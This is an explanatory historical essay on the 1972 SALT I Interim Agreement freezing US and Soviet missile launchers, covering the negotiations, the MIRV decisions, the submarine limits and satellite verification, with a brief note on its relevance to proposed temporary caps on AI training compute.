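# The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972: a five-year missile freeze pending a fuller treaty, and its value as a model for a temporary cap on AI training

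## Strategic missiles, arms talks and the idea of an interim freeze

Under the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for their long-range nuclear missiles for five years. President Richard Nixon and General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had opened in Helsinki in November 1969. On the same day they signed the companion Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against such missiles. No earlier agreement between the two countries had limited their nuclear weapons systems, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, a reference page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Both governments regarded the freeze as a stopgap and undertook to keep negotiating until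 they could replace it with a broader agreement.

### Launchers, missiles and warheads

Three kinds of weapon could carry a nuclear explosive from one superpower to the other. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket that burns for a few minutes, leaves the atmosphere and coasts to its target. An agreed statement attached to the *Interim Agreement* defines ICBMs as missiles that can fly further than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. The usual threshold today is 5,500 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in a submarine, which is hard for an enemy to find at sea. Heavy bombers have intercontinental range and take hours to arrive, but each can carry many weapons.

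The Interim Agreement covered only missiles and counted them by launcher, meaning the silo, pad or submarine tube from which a missile is fired. A launcher count does not give the total number of missiles, since a country can keep spares in a warehouse, or the number of warheads, the nuclear explosives that missiles carry. Launchers suited the negotiators because they could be counted from a distance. A silo is a large concrete structure in a fixed place, and each side could photograph the other's silos with its own satellites. These satellites, together with radars and listening posts, let each side check the freeze without inspectors on the other's soil. Diplomats called them "national technical means" of verification.

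Photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone. Decades later, in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, Norris and Cochran (1997) still wrote that neither they nor American intelligence knew exactly how many warheads the Soviet multiple-warhead ICBMs carried. For their tables, they assumed the maximum each missile could hold or used the number from treaty counting rules.

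This mattered because the United States was introducing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) just as the talks began. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and releases each on a course to its own target. The older multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV) system also put several warheads on a missile, but they all came down in the same area, so many tables count them as one. The American Minuteman III, an ICBM that entered service in August 1970, carried up to three MIRV warheads. The Poseidon, an SLBM that first went on patrol in March 1971, typically carried ten. Both fitted into converted launchers that had held older missiles, so the United States could multiply its warheads without digging new silos.

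The number of warheads a missile can carry depends on its throw-weight, the weight of warheads and guidance equipment it can deliver. Soviet missiles had more throw-weight than American ones. The largest, which NATO called the SS-9, carried in its main versions a single warhead that Norris and Cochran put at 12 to 25 megatons. Each warhead on an American Minuteman III had a yield of 170 kilotons, roughly a hundredth as much. The Soviet Union had no operational MIRVs in 1972, but once its engineers mastered them, a missile the size of the SS-9 would have room for many warheads.

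### Why defence and offence came to the same table

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to destroy warheads in flight. In 1972 such systems consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers, and radars to track the target and guide the interceptor. The Soviet Union had one, around Moscow. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that it had four complexes with 16 launchers each, 64 in all. NATO official H. B. Seik (1973) reprinted his testimony in *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence*. The United States had planned defences at twelve sites and begun building at two, both ICBM fields.

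A missile shield around a city or a missile field could give the other side a reason to build more offensive weapons. Each side's deterrent relied on being able to strike back after absorbing a first blow, and the missiles that survived that blow would then have to get through the enemy's defences. Suppose a country expects to have 200 warheads left and its rival builds 100 good interceptors. The country can restore its position by adding another 100 warheads, which MIRVs made fairly cheap. The rival then needs more interceptors, and the cycle repeats. Limiting defences removed one reason for adding offence. The Department of State (1972) gave this rationale when it submitted the two accords to Nixon, stating that effective limits on ABM systems would help to curb the competition in offensive arms.

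The United States also had reason to make limits on defences depend on limits on offensive weapons. The heavy Soviet missiles looked like a possible threat to American ICBMs even in hardened silos, and the two American ABM sites were there to protect those silos. Giving up most of that protection while the threat kept growing would have been a poor trade. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), attributed to the office of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, treats the survival of American missiles on the ground and their ability to penetrate Soviet defences afterwards as equally serious problems. Moscow at one stage wanted to settle defences alone and leave offensive weapons for later, but Washington insisted on at least a beginning with both, and the result was a pair of accords.

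### The two arsenals, 1969–1972

When the talks opened, the United States had stopped adding missile launchers, but the Soviet Union was still building them. The United States had held 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs since 1967, and according to the briefing notes it did not intend to build more land-based missiles. Its next class of submarine would not be ready until 1978 at the earliest. The fullest yearly figures are in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, a set of tables that Norris, Arkin and Cochran compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

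| End of year | US 1969 | US 1972 | USSR 1969 | USSR 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,053 | 1,547 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 656 | 221 | 503 |
| Bombers | 399 | 457 | 157 | 157 |
| All launchers and bombers | 2,109 | 2,167 | 1,431 | 2,207 |
| ICBM warheads | 1,044 | 1,644 | 1,053 | 1,547 |
| SLBM warheads | 656 | 2,384 | 194 | 458 |
| Bomber weapons | 3,036 | 3,573 | 568 | 568 |
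| All warheads | 4,736 | 7,601 | 1,815 | 2,573 |

In three years the Soviet Union went from well behind the United States in launchers and bombers to slightly ahead. Over the same period the United States added no missile launchers, but its missile warheads rose from 1,700 to 4,028. Most of the increase came from submarines. The 1972 total of 2,384 SLBM warheads is consistent with 192 tubes holding ten-warhead Poseidons and the other 464 holding older missiles, each counted as one warhead. On that count, converting a tube to Poseidon added nine warheads without changing the number of launchers.

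The Soviet buildup was also uneven, and by the time the agreement was signed, most of the growth was in submarine launchers. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, an official American narrative hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, puts Soviet deployment at some 200 ICBMs a year during the talks. That is roughly right as an average, but in the yearly tables the increase falls from 308 in 1970 to 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972, while the submarine force grew by 90 to 96 launchers in each of those years.

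When Nixon and Brezhnev signed, American officials estimated the Soviet total at about 1,618 ICBM launchers, including those under construction. Moorer's figure for mid-1972 was 1,527 operational, which leaves about 91 to be completed. CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* gives the same 1,527 for 1 October 1972. That count includes launchers regardless of target, and 120 of them, at two sites in Ukraine, were possibly meant for European targets.

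Warhead totals are less certain than launcher totals. The Pentagon published lower warhead totals at the time, with 4,200 American and 1,350 Soviet in September 1969, and 5,700 and 2,500 in mid-1972. Norris and colleagues think that official figures left out many bomber weapons and reserves. The ratio of American to Soviet warheads rises in one series and falls in the other, but in both the United States had more than twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1972.

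Which side was ahead depended on what one counted, so no single number could represent the balance, though any freeze would have to choose one. Moorer told the Senate in March 1973 that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in delivery vehicles (missile launchers and bombers together) and far surpassed it in total explosive power, and that the United States was likely to keep its lead for another five years only in warheads. He added that even this was uncertain, because Soviet throw-weight would let Moscow catch up quickly if it moved vigorously into MIRVs. American aircraft in Europe and on carriers could also reach Soviet territory, while Soviet medium-range missiles could hit Western Europe but not the United States, and the two governments disagreed about which of these to count.

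### Two accords and the idea of an interim agreement

The two SALT I accords differed in duration and legal form. The ABM Treaty was to last indefinitely and, as a treaty, needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. It allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around an ICBM field, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. The Interim Agreement was to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. The Department of State recommended that both houses of Congress approve it by joint resolution, which takes a simple majority in each and produces what lawyers call a congressional-executive agreement. Either side could withdraw from either accord on six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The Interim Agreement could enter into force only along with the ABM Treaty, and both did so on 3 October 1972.

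An interim agreement is a limited measure that freezes a situation while the parties negotiate a fuller agreement. It covers what they can settle quickly and sets the rest aside. The 1972 text, as is typical of such agreements, requires the parties to continue active negotiations and provides that its terms will not prejudice those of any later agreement. A government can therefore accept an unequal number for now without accepting it permanently.

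The case for an interim freeze is that arsenals can keep growing during negotiations. The Soviet Union added about 500 ICBM launchers during the SALT I talks, and it is hard to write a treaty when the balance shifts every few months. Countries may also build weapons during talks to have more to bargain with, and a freeze reduces that incentive.

A freeze also preserves whatever advantage exists on the day it begins, which gives the side that is behind a reason to refuse. The United States proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic weapons as early as January 1964. The Soviet Union refused because it was far behind: Norris and colleagues count 425 Soviet launchers and bombers at the end of that year against 2,012 American ones. By 1972 the totals were nearly level, and both governments could agree to a freeze. The MIRV programme probably made it easier for Washington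 too, since a freeze on launchers did not restrict MIRVs, the one thing the United States was actively expanding. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the American lead in deployable MIRVs at five years, the same length as the planned freeze.

Frontier AI training produces models that are among the most capable of their day, usually by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training compute is the total arithmetic involved, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a training cap is an agreed limit on training compute or on the hardware used for training. Such a cap would not by itself stop developers from getting more capability out of the same amount of compute, just as a fixed number of silos did not stop the growth in warheads. Some current proposals would impose a training cap for a limited time while governments work out something more lasting, which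 is why the 1972 freeze now attracts interest as a model.

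## How the talks settled for a partial freeze, 1969–1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began more than a year late. President Lyndon Johnson had planned to visit the Soviet Union for their opening on 30 September 1968, and his officials had already agreed on an American position. On 20 August, the day before the planned announcement, Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia, and the visit was never announced. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who became executive secretary of the American delegation, described these events in *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998), an oral history by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. Nixon, who took office in January 1969, was in no hurry to begin. According to *The New Balance in Asia*, a chapter of the book *Three and a Half Powers*, he was determined not to start talks on terms that would limit American freedom to develop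 an ABM system and MIRVs.

The delay mattered most for MIRVs. The United States had first flight-tested missiles with MIRVs in August 1968, a few days before the invasion, so a ban on flight tests that autumn would have stopped American testing soon after it began. When the two delegations discussed the subject in the spring of 1970, the Americans had finished testing and the Soviets had not started, so a test ban would have locked in an American lead. Johnson might not have offered a ban in 1968 anyway. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger wrote that Johnson had decided to go ahead with MIRVs and that the Nixon administration had made the decision irrevocable.

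### What each side wanted to limit

Gerard Smith, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation. The first session, in Helsinki at the end of 1969, lasted about six weeks and was mostly exploratory. In 1986, Smith told WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that the Soviet delegates' bluntness about missile defence had surprised him. They said they had once thought it humane because it would protect people, but had concluded that a race in defences would drive a race in offensive weapons.

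The Soviet delegates were also willing to discuss offensive weapons, but they wanted the count to include forward-based systems, meaning American nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe and on carriers. Smith thought they were partly trying to upset the NATO allies. He also thought their concern was reasonable, because he had once seen an estimate that these aircraft and other non-strategic forces could destroy about 20 per cent of the targets that interested American planners. Washington refused to count them, and talks on a comprehensive limit on offensive weapons stalled over which weapons were "strategic".

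The American side created some of its own difficulties over missile defence. In 1970 it offered the Soviet Union a choice of limits, one of which allowed each side to defend only its capital. The Soviet Union already had interceptors around Moscow, so it accepted that option. The United States then reconsidered, because its own system was meant to protect missile fields in the west and voters might resent a defence that covered politicians but not them. It withdrew the offer and asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, then three to one, then two to one. Smith thought these ratios had no chance of being accepted and said they delayed the talks by months.

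Meanwhile, Moscow was moving towards an agreement on missile defences alone. After an evening with Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin on the presidential yacht in June 1970, Kissinger reported to Nixon that the Soviets defined a limited agreement as one restricting ABMs to defence against attacks by third countries. Nixon underlined the sentence and wrote "very significant! China" next to it. This account comes from the notes to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, a chapter of volume XXXII of *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976*, the declassified record of the talks.

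In December 1970 the Soviet Union formally proposed concluding an ABM agreement first and leaving offensive limits for later. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control* points out that this would have let the Soviets continue modernising their missiles. Some American officials and outside experts still favoured the idea because they expected strict limits on defences to slow the offensive buildup by themselves. But Smith, like Nixon, believed that a treaty on defences would not last without some restraint on offensive weapons.

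### The MIRV exchange of 1970

The White House had forbidden the delegation even to mention MIRVs at Helsinki, but pressure from Congress changed that over the winter. Smith also argued that MIRVs were the only offensive weapons the United States was then building, so they were the only thing it could give up in return for large Soviet sacrifices. On 13 March 1970 Ronald Spiers, who ran the State Department's political-military bureau, argued in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that a MIRV ban combined with very low ABM levels would best serve American security. He wanted the delegation to keep that option open at Vienna, where the next session was to begin in April, and to find out what the Soviets thought, but he did not insist on securing it there.

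After a National Security Council meeting on 25 March, Nixon ordered officials to develop four options, which *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (Kissinger, 1970) outlined. Three permitted MIRVs. The fourth banned MIRVs and either limited ABM systems to the defence of capitals or banned them too.

Nixon authorized an offer on MIRVs. After the Soviets answered it, the American delegation asked Washington for permission to amend the offer. The three versions compare as follows.

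| | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American offer | banned | allowed | banned | required |
| Soviet counter-offer | allowed | banned | banned | refused |
| Amendment the US delegation requested | banned | banned | banned | required |

Smith at first misremembered these terms in 1986 and then corrected himself. His corrected version matches the 1972 briefing notes from Kissinger's office.

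The American offer put Moscow at a disadvantage because it left MIRV production unrestricted, as Garthoff explained in his interview with WGBH. The United States had already tested a MIRV and could legally keep manufacturing them by the thousand, so long as it did not mount them on missiles. The Soviet Union could not run the tests it needed to develop one. If the agreement broke down, only the United States would have a stockpile. Smith also recalled, less certainly, that the offer called for cuts in Soviet defences against aircraft. It also required inspectors on Soviet soil, a demand that had blocked earlier negotiations. The Soviet government was so secretive that its generals disliked letting their own diplomats hear how many submarines it had.

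The Soviet counter-offer had the opposite fault. It would have stopped the Americans as they were going into production while letting Soviet engineers test until they caught up. It was also very hard to verify, because satellites cannot show what a factory is making. Test flights can be tracked by radars and listening posts. Garthoff called a testing ban "the real handle" on verification, because a country that had never tested a MIRV was unlikely to trust its deterrent to one. This reasoning was especially strong in 1970, when the Soviet Union had not yet tested any.

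That makes the American insistence on inspectors harder to understand. Kissinger's office described testing and deployment as the easiest activities to verify and said the Soviet version needed inspection, yet Smith and Garthoff both remembered inspection as a condition of the American offer. Officials did worry about cheating. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* (1969) show that Kissinger wanted an agreed answer on who would gain from each kind of ban and on the risk of secret tests. Smith thought Nixon had attached impossible conditions because he was not committed to the proposal.

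The amendment would have closed the loophole that Moscow could least accept. Garthoff stressed that the delegation wanted only to add a ban on production and would keep everything else in the offer, including inspection, but Washington refused.

### Whether either side wanted a ban

Smith, who called one chapter of his memoir *Doubletalk* (1980) "The great MIRV mystery", came to suspect that the two governments had an unspoken agreement to leave MIRVs alone. There is strong evidence that the American side wanted to do so. The Joint Chiefs did not want to lose the one system in which the United States was well ahead, and they warned that rules on the number and type of warheads would make verification too complicated. Smith believed that Nixon also doubted he could get limits on both ABMs and MIRVs through Congress. In *Time*, Kissinger gave two more reasons: MIRVs were the only funded programme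 that could answer the Soviet missile buildup, and the administration doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future.

Kissinger added that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. Smith was inclined to agree that they had not pressed for one. He also recalled that Dobrynin asked Kissinger in 1971 whether an agreement had to include MIRVs, and that Kissinger indicated it did not. Garthoff, however, reported that senior Soviet officials told him they believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even though it would have left the United States as the only country to have tested a MIRV. This is second-hand opinion, but Kissinger's confidence that Moscow would have refused has no better support, because the White House did not want a ban and turned down the one amendment that would have tested that.

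Smith had warned the National Security Council that if MIRVs went ahead, the Soviets would eventually have them and Americans would then complain that their own ICBMs were vulnerable. Both happened, in that order, during the freeze.

### Why a freeze and not reductions

The four options of March 1970 also included reductions, but only in a version that permitted MIRVs. Smith recalled that his government was unsure that year whether it wanted large cuts in offensive forces or a ceiling at existing numbers. The government proposed cuts but eventually accepted the ceiling.

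The American delegation was divided over how much a first agreement should cover. General Royal Allison, who represented the Joint Chiefs, wanted a simple agreement covering large objects such as launchers and radars. Paul Nitze, who represented the office of the Secretary of Defense, worried about the Soviet advantage in throw-weight and wanted tight controls on radars. A freeze on launchers was much closer to Allison's idea. Unlike cuts, it also spared the negotiators from deciding how many American missiles should be cut for each larger Soviet one, or whether aircraft in Germany counted toward the total.

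With MIRVs excluded from the negotiations, a freeze on launchers required Washington to give up little, but it also left the American negotiators with little to trade. Smith thought they had some leverage because the United States could start building ICBMs, submarines and bombers again, and Moscow had an interest in preventing that. The stronger inducement was probably the American ABM programme, which the Soviets had wanted to limit since the first session. Smith thought so at the time, and was willing to lobby senators privately for ABM funding because he expected Moscow to be less ready to give up its own system if the Senate had already cancelled the American one.

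By the summer of 1970, hopes for a broader agreement were low. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of Kissinger's staff, drafted a forecast so gloomy that a colleague, Winston Lord, wondered in a covering note why the United States would want an agreement at all. Nixon called the forecast "a very thoughtful paper" and restricted its circulation.

### The private channel and the announcement of 20 May 1971

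Kissinger and Dobrynin broke the deadlock through a private channel, without the knowledge of the American delegation or other senior American officials. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition recounts that on 9 January 1971 Kissinger proposed to Dobrynin that the two countries conclude an ABM agreement together with a freeze on offensive weapons. Nixon followed with a letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on 17 February. Soviet negotiators knew about the channel and at times tried to take advantage of it, according to the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). The blog quotes a conversation of 11 March in which Kissinger and Nixon complained that Dobrynin was sounding Smith out for better terms without telling him about the letter.

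The secrecy nearly wrecked the arrangement in May. At a dinner on 4 May, Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, raised the idea of coupling ABM limits with restraint on ICBMs. The following Sunday he elaborated for five hours during a boat trip. Smith reported this to Washington as a new Soviet proposal, but it was close to what Kissinger had offered Dobrynin in January, and Nixon was still waiting for an official answer.

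Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on the morning of 11 May to complain. According to the transcript in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to propose anything and that Smith must have misunderstood him. Kissinger could not correct Smith, or tell anyone else that this was not the Soviet position, without revealing that he had been talking to Dobrynin.

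Over the next two days, Kissinger and Dobrynin worked on a joint letter from Nixon and Kosygin. The Soviet draft no longer required each side to confine its defences to its capital, but they still disagreed about timing. The draft said that the two sides would have "discussed" the offensive freeze by the time they concluded the ABM agreement, which might have allowed Moscow to sign the ABM agreement while still negotiating the freeze. Kissinger wanted "elaborated" or "worked on". Dobrynin warned that going back to Moscow over the word would take two weeks. He suggested that Kissinger instead hand him an oral note recording the Soviet assurance that the two agreements would be concluded together. Dobrynin remarked that in nine years in his post he had never seen his whole government work on each sentence.

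On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate that year on an agreement to limit ABMs, and that they would agree on certain measures to limit offensive weapons alongside it. Moscow gave up its insistence on settling defences first, and Washington accepted that offensive weapons would get only a partial, provisional limit. From then on the talks were heading for two agreements of unequal scope.

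Smith learned of all this over breakfast with Kissinger shortly before the announcement. He told Kissinger that the product mattered more than the process, though he later wondered whether he should have resigned. He also argued that the delegations had been discussing the same deal in October 1970, so the secrecy had gained nothing and delayed the deal by seven months. His claim is hard to reconcile with the Soviet proposal of December 1970 to leave offensive limits for later, or with the telegram Dobrynin read to Kissinger on 11 May, in which Semenov still said the freeze should be settled after the ABM agreement. The channel does seem to have secured the promise that the two would be settled together. In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger lists the agreed approach of May 1971 first among the channel's results.

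### Bringing in the submarines

The channel did more harm on submarines. The phrase "certain measures" left open which weapons the freeze would cover, and Smith recalled that Kissinger had told Dobrynin the United States would accept an agreement with or without SLBMs. Smith took this as a signal to the Soviets that they need not worry about the terms. A freeze without submarines would have been a poor bargain because it would have covered Soviet ICBM construction, which was already slowing, and left out the Soviet submarine force, which was still growing.

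Nixon addressed this in his instructions for the last round, in the spring of 1972, which the State Department series prints as *National Security Decision Memorandum 158*. He told the delegation to press for limits on submarine launchers and gave it two concessions to offer. The first was to freeze the submarine force as of the date of signature instead of 31 July 1971, the date Washington had wanted. The Soviets could then keep whatever they had started building in between.

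The second was on missile defence. If Moscow agreed to include submarines, the United States would accept two ABM sites on each side with up to 200 interceptors in total, and the Soviet Union could defend an ICBM field as well as its capital. Smith was to raise this privately with Semenov and propose it formally only if the Soviets indicated that they would include submarines. Nixon still did not treat submarines as essential. If Moscow was still refusing after three weeks, the delegation was to send him recommendations for next steps.

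Nixon was firmer about how long the freeze should last, setting a minimum of five years. The Americans had also proposed a clause that would let a party leave the ABM Treaty if five more years of negotiation produced no fuller agreement on offensive weapons. Nixon was prepared to drop the clause if the United States could declare in some other way that such a failure might jeopardize its supreme interests and so justify withdrawal. He hoped this would make the permanent ABM Treaty depend on progress beyond a temporary freeze on offensive weapons.

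On a secret visit to Moscow in April 1972, Kissinger settled the terms for including submarines in the freeze, again without telling Smith beforehand. The terms allowed the Soviet Union more missile submarines than the United States. Smith saw little military danger in this, because American submarines were better and could stay on patrol longer, but he thought it would look bad for a president to sign such unequal numbers. He tried to improve the terms at a National Security Council meeting, where Kissinger replied that Smith had drafted the relevant letter himself. Nixon cut in with "Bullshit!" when Smith said that someone had changed it.

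The numbers depended on how many submarines the Soviet Union already had under construction, and Moscow claimed many more than American intelligence could identify. The two sides may also have meant different things by "under construction". Few people understood the resulting formula. After the signing, Smith returned to Washington and asked the White House for a paper stating exactly what the two countries had agreed. It took five drafts to produce one that was internally consistent.

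Two late shocks showed how much each government wanted an agreement. American attacks on the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong that spring hit a Soviet ship, and Nixon told Smith to prepare a statement for a break in the talks. The Soviet delegates heard the news but carried on as before. Then, with Nixon already in Moscow, a dispute over the definition of a heavy missile threatened both accords. Smith cabled the president that an ABM treaty alone would be better than losing both. Such a treaty would also have been close to what Moscow had proposed in December 1970. Nixon did not have to make that choice, and on 26 May the delegations worked out the remaining details in Helsinki and flew to Moscow together in an American propeller plane for the signing.

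## What the agreement froze and what it left out, May 1972

The *Interim Agreement* has eight articles and a short protocol, none of which gives a number for land-based missiles. Article I forbids both countries to start building additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The usual totals, 1,054 American ICBM launchers and about 1,618 Soviet ones, are American counts. According to a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Brezhnev later remarked to Kissinger that the United States had published the launcher figures and the Soviet Union had not. The ban could work without an agreed total because starting a new silo would break it, however many a country already had.

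### The eight articles

The State Department (1972) explained each article when it submitted the accords to Nixon that June. Article I's ban on new launchers covered both silos and unprotected launch pads. Each country could finish the launchers it was actively building, but it could not resume work it had suspended. The ban also prevented either country from relocating launchers, since that would mean building new ones elsewhere. Test and training launchers were exempt, though the two sides agreed not to increase their number significantly.

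Article II stopped either country from converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs. The SS-9 was the only modern heavy ICBM then in service. The light missiles were the American Minuteman and the Soviet SS-11 and SS-13. The older ones, from before 1964, were the American Titan and the Soviet SS-7 and SS-8. Together with Article I, this capped Soviet heavy launchers at the number already built or under construction. The United States gave up nothing, because it had no modern heavy missile and no plans to build one.

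Article III and the protocol set limits on missile submarines. Article IV lets both sides modernise and replace their missiles and launchers within the other limits, and the State Department assured Nixon that this would not affect the conversions to Minuteman III and Poseidon. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for a meeting in Brezhnev's Kremlin office on 23 May, Brezhnev objected to the word "replacement", saying that military men would want to replace each missile with a more powerful one and the factories would work full blast. Kissinger answered that the wording had been settled since January 1971, and Brezhnev did not press the point.

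Article V deals with verification, and Article VI sends questions about compliance to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the ABM Treaty created. Articles VII and VIII require both countries to keep negotiating and set a five-year term, which runs from entry into force "unless replaced earlier" by a fuller agreement. Either country may withdraw on six months' notice, but it must state the extraordinary events behind its decision. Neither article provides for an extension.

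The five-year term was still open to discussion three days before the signing. Brezhnev asked Nixon why they had chosen five years and suggested ten. Kissinger reminded him that the Soviet side had started at 18 months, though Brezhnev remembered three years. Brezhnev also proposed making the submarine numbers permanent. Nixon refused, saying that people could count and that the United States was behind, with 710 launchers to the Soviet Union's 950.

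### Submarines and the launcher arithmetic

The protocol allowed the United States up to 710 SLBM launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. *SALT II*, a Defense Department official history, instead gives the American ceiling as 744 launchers. Above a baseline of 656 launchers for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, each new submarine launcher had to replace either an ICBM launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a launcher on an older submarine. If each country had traded in old ICBM launchers until it reached its SLBM ceiling, the totals would have been as follows.

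| | ICBM launchers | SLBM launchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, baseline | 1,054 | 656 | 1,710 |
| United States, after exchanging 54 | 1,000 | 710 | 1,710 |
| Soviet Union, baseline | 1,618 | 740 | 2,358 |
| Soviet Union, after exchanging 210 | 1,408 | 950 | 2,358 |

The exchange moved launchers from land to sea and left each side's total unchanged. The 54 American launchers were Titans. Three more submarines with 16 tubes each would have replaced only 48 of them, and Nixon told Brezhnev privately that he would not build those submarines.

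The Soviet baseline was much less solid. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, explained the figure of 740 to Kissinger. American intelligence was confident that the Soviet Union had 209 launchers for the old SS-7 and SS-8. Subtracting these from the ceiling of 950 gives 741, which the Americans rounded to 740, so the exchange comes to 210 launchers rather than 209. The figure also fell within the CIA's estimate of 708 to 752 launchers on Soviet submarines, with 608 to 652 on the modern boats that NATO called the Y class and about 100 on the older G and H classes. Smith called 740 "a relatively safe arbitrary figure" towards the high end of that range.

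The two sides still disagreed about what the 740 included the day before the signing. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* for 25 May records Kissinger bargaining with Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers. Smirnov proposed a baseline of 48 modern submarines with 16 launchers each, or 768. Kissinger did not believe the Soviet Union had 48. He said the Senate would reject the accords if Moscow could go on building for years without retiring anything, and he wanted 740 to include the old missiles on both the G and H classes.

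At half past six, Smirnov said that the figure of 740 covered the missiles on every nuclear-powered submarine. That included the H class, which had about 30 missiles, but excluded the diesel-powered G class, which by Kissinger's count had about 70. When they met again at 11.30 that night, Kissinger offered to leave the old G-class missiles uncounted if the protocol said that modern missiles on any submarine would count towards the ceiling. The final text includes that provision, but it was narrower than what Washington had asked for. The secretary of defense, the director of the CIA and Moorer had all just told Kissinger that the limit had to cover missiles of any type on any submarine.

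The concession also made the baseline more generous to the Soviet Union. Without the G class, the American estimate of Soviet launchers falls to between 638 and 682, but the baseline stayed at 740. On those figures, the Soviet Union could add between 58 and 102 submarine launchers before it had to dismantle anything. Smith had preferred to avoid this by counting the first submarine begun after signature as a replacement, however many the Soviet Union already had. Kissinger proposed the same rule to Gromyko and Smirnov, but they insisted on a fixed number.

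Kissinger later calculated that the Soviet Union would have to give up 240 old missiles, 210 on land and 30 on H-class submarines, to have 950 modern ones at sea. It kept the H-class missiles and so could have only 920 modern ones.

The Soviet total was 648 launchers higher than the American one, with or without the exchanges. The two governments explained the gap differently. According to the Defense Department history, the higher Soviet ceiling made up for American leads in warheads, MIRV technology and accuracy. Smirnov justified it by America's geography and forward bases. Kissinger also used the geographical argument to defend the submarine numbers to Gromyko, but the United States did not publicly accept that Moscow was owed anything for submarine bases.

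### Counting from orbit

The freeze limited launchers rather than warheads because there were no inspectors on site, and satellites could count only launchers. Another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records Brezhnev later telling Kissinger that national means of detection could not control multiple warheads. The freeze also left MIRV flight tests unrestricted, though they were easier to monitor than warheads.

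Under Article V, each side uses its own national technical means to check the other, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Neither side may interfere with the other's means, which the State Department took to prohibit interference with a satellite in orbit. Nor may either side use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification. The two countries had been photographing each other without permission, and each now promised to leave the other's satellites alone.

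The ban on concealment had a large exception. Neither country had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. This mattered most for submarines, whose launchers are hardest to count while the boat is being built. On 20 May the American delegation stressed the importance it attached to Article V where submarines were being fitted out or berthed, but the Soviet Union gave no matching assurance.

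The delegations did not agree on when a submarine launcher counted as "under construction" either. Smith had proposed counting it once the boat was on the building ways, in a launch basin, being fitted out or on sea trials. The Soviet side had not accepted this when he wrote to Kissinger, and no such definition appears among the final statements. The agreement used a figure of 740 launchers instead. For the 741st launcher on a nuclear-powered submarine and each one after it, the Soviet Union had to start dismantling an old launcher by the time the replacement boat began sea trials, and finish "in the shortest possible agreed period of time". Both the dismantling and the sea trials would be fairly easy to see.

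If one side saw something suspicious, it could raise the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, and the other could voluntarily supply information to clear it up. The agreement provided no judge or penalty. A country still dissatisfied could negotiate further or give notice to withdraw.

### Three kinds of statement

Much of the Interim Agreement's detail is in attached statements, whose force depends on how far both sides agreed to them. On 26 May the two heads of delegation initialled five agreed statements on the Interim Agreement. These include the definition of an ICBM, permission to finish launchers under active construction and a rule against significantly enlarging silos. Because these were joint texts, each government could hold the other to the wording.

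For each of the three common understandings, one negotiator read out a position and the other confirmed it. In one, Smith and Semenov agreed that a "significant" increase in a silo meant more than 10–15 per cent of its present dimensions. In another, the two delegations agreed to a standstill, under which both sides would observe the terms from the day of signature. The third dealt with consultation until the Standing Consultative Commission was in place, and Semenov's agreement to it was subject to confirmation by his government. The White House evidently regarded common understandings as commitments too, because its release of the texts listed them with the initialled statements under "Agreed Interpretations".

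A unilateral statement committed only the government that made it. That government could use it to warn the other side how it would react to a particular step, but the statement could not make that step a violation. The Americans made four, including one that tied the ABM Treaty to a fuller accord within five years, and the Soviets made one, which the Americans twice rejected. Brezhnev disliked the practice and told Nixon that it would look like one agreement in Moscow and another in Washington, and that people in the Soviet Union would ask what sort of agreement needed unilateral statements.

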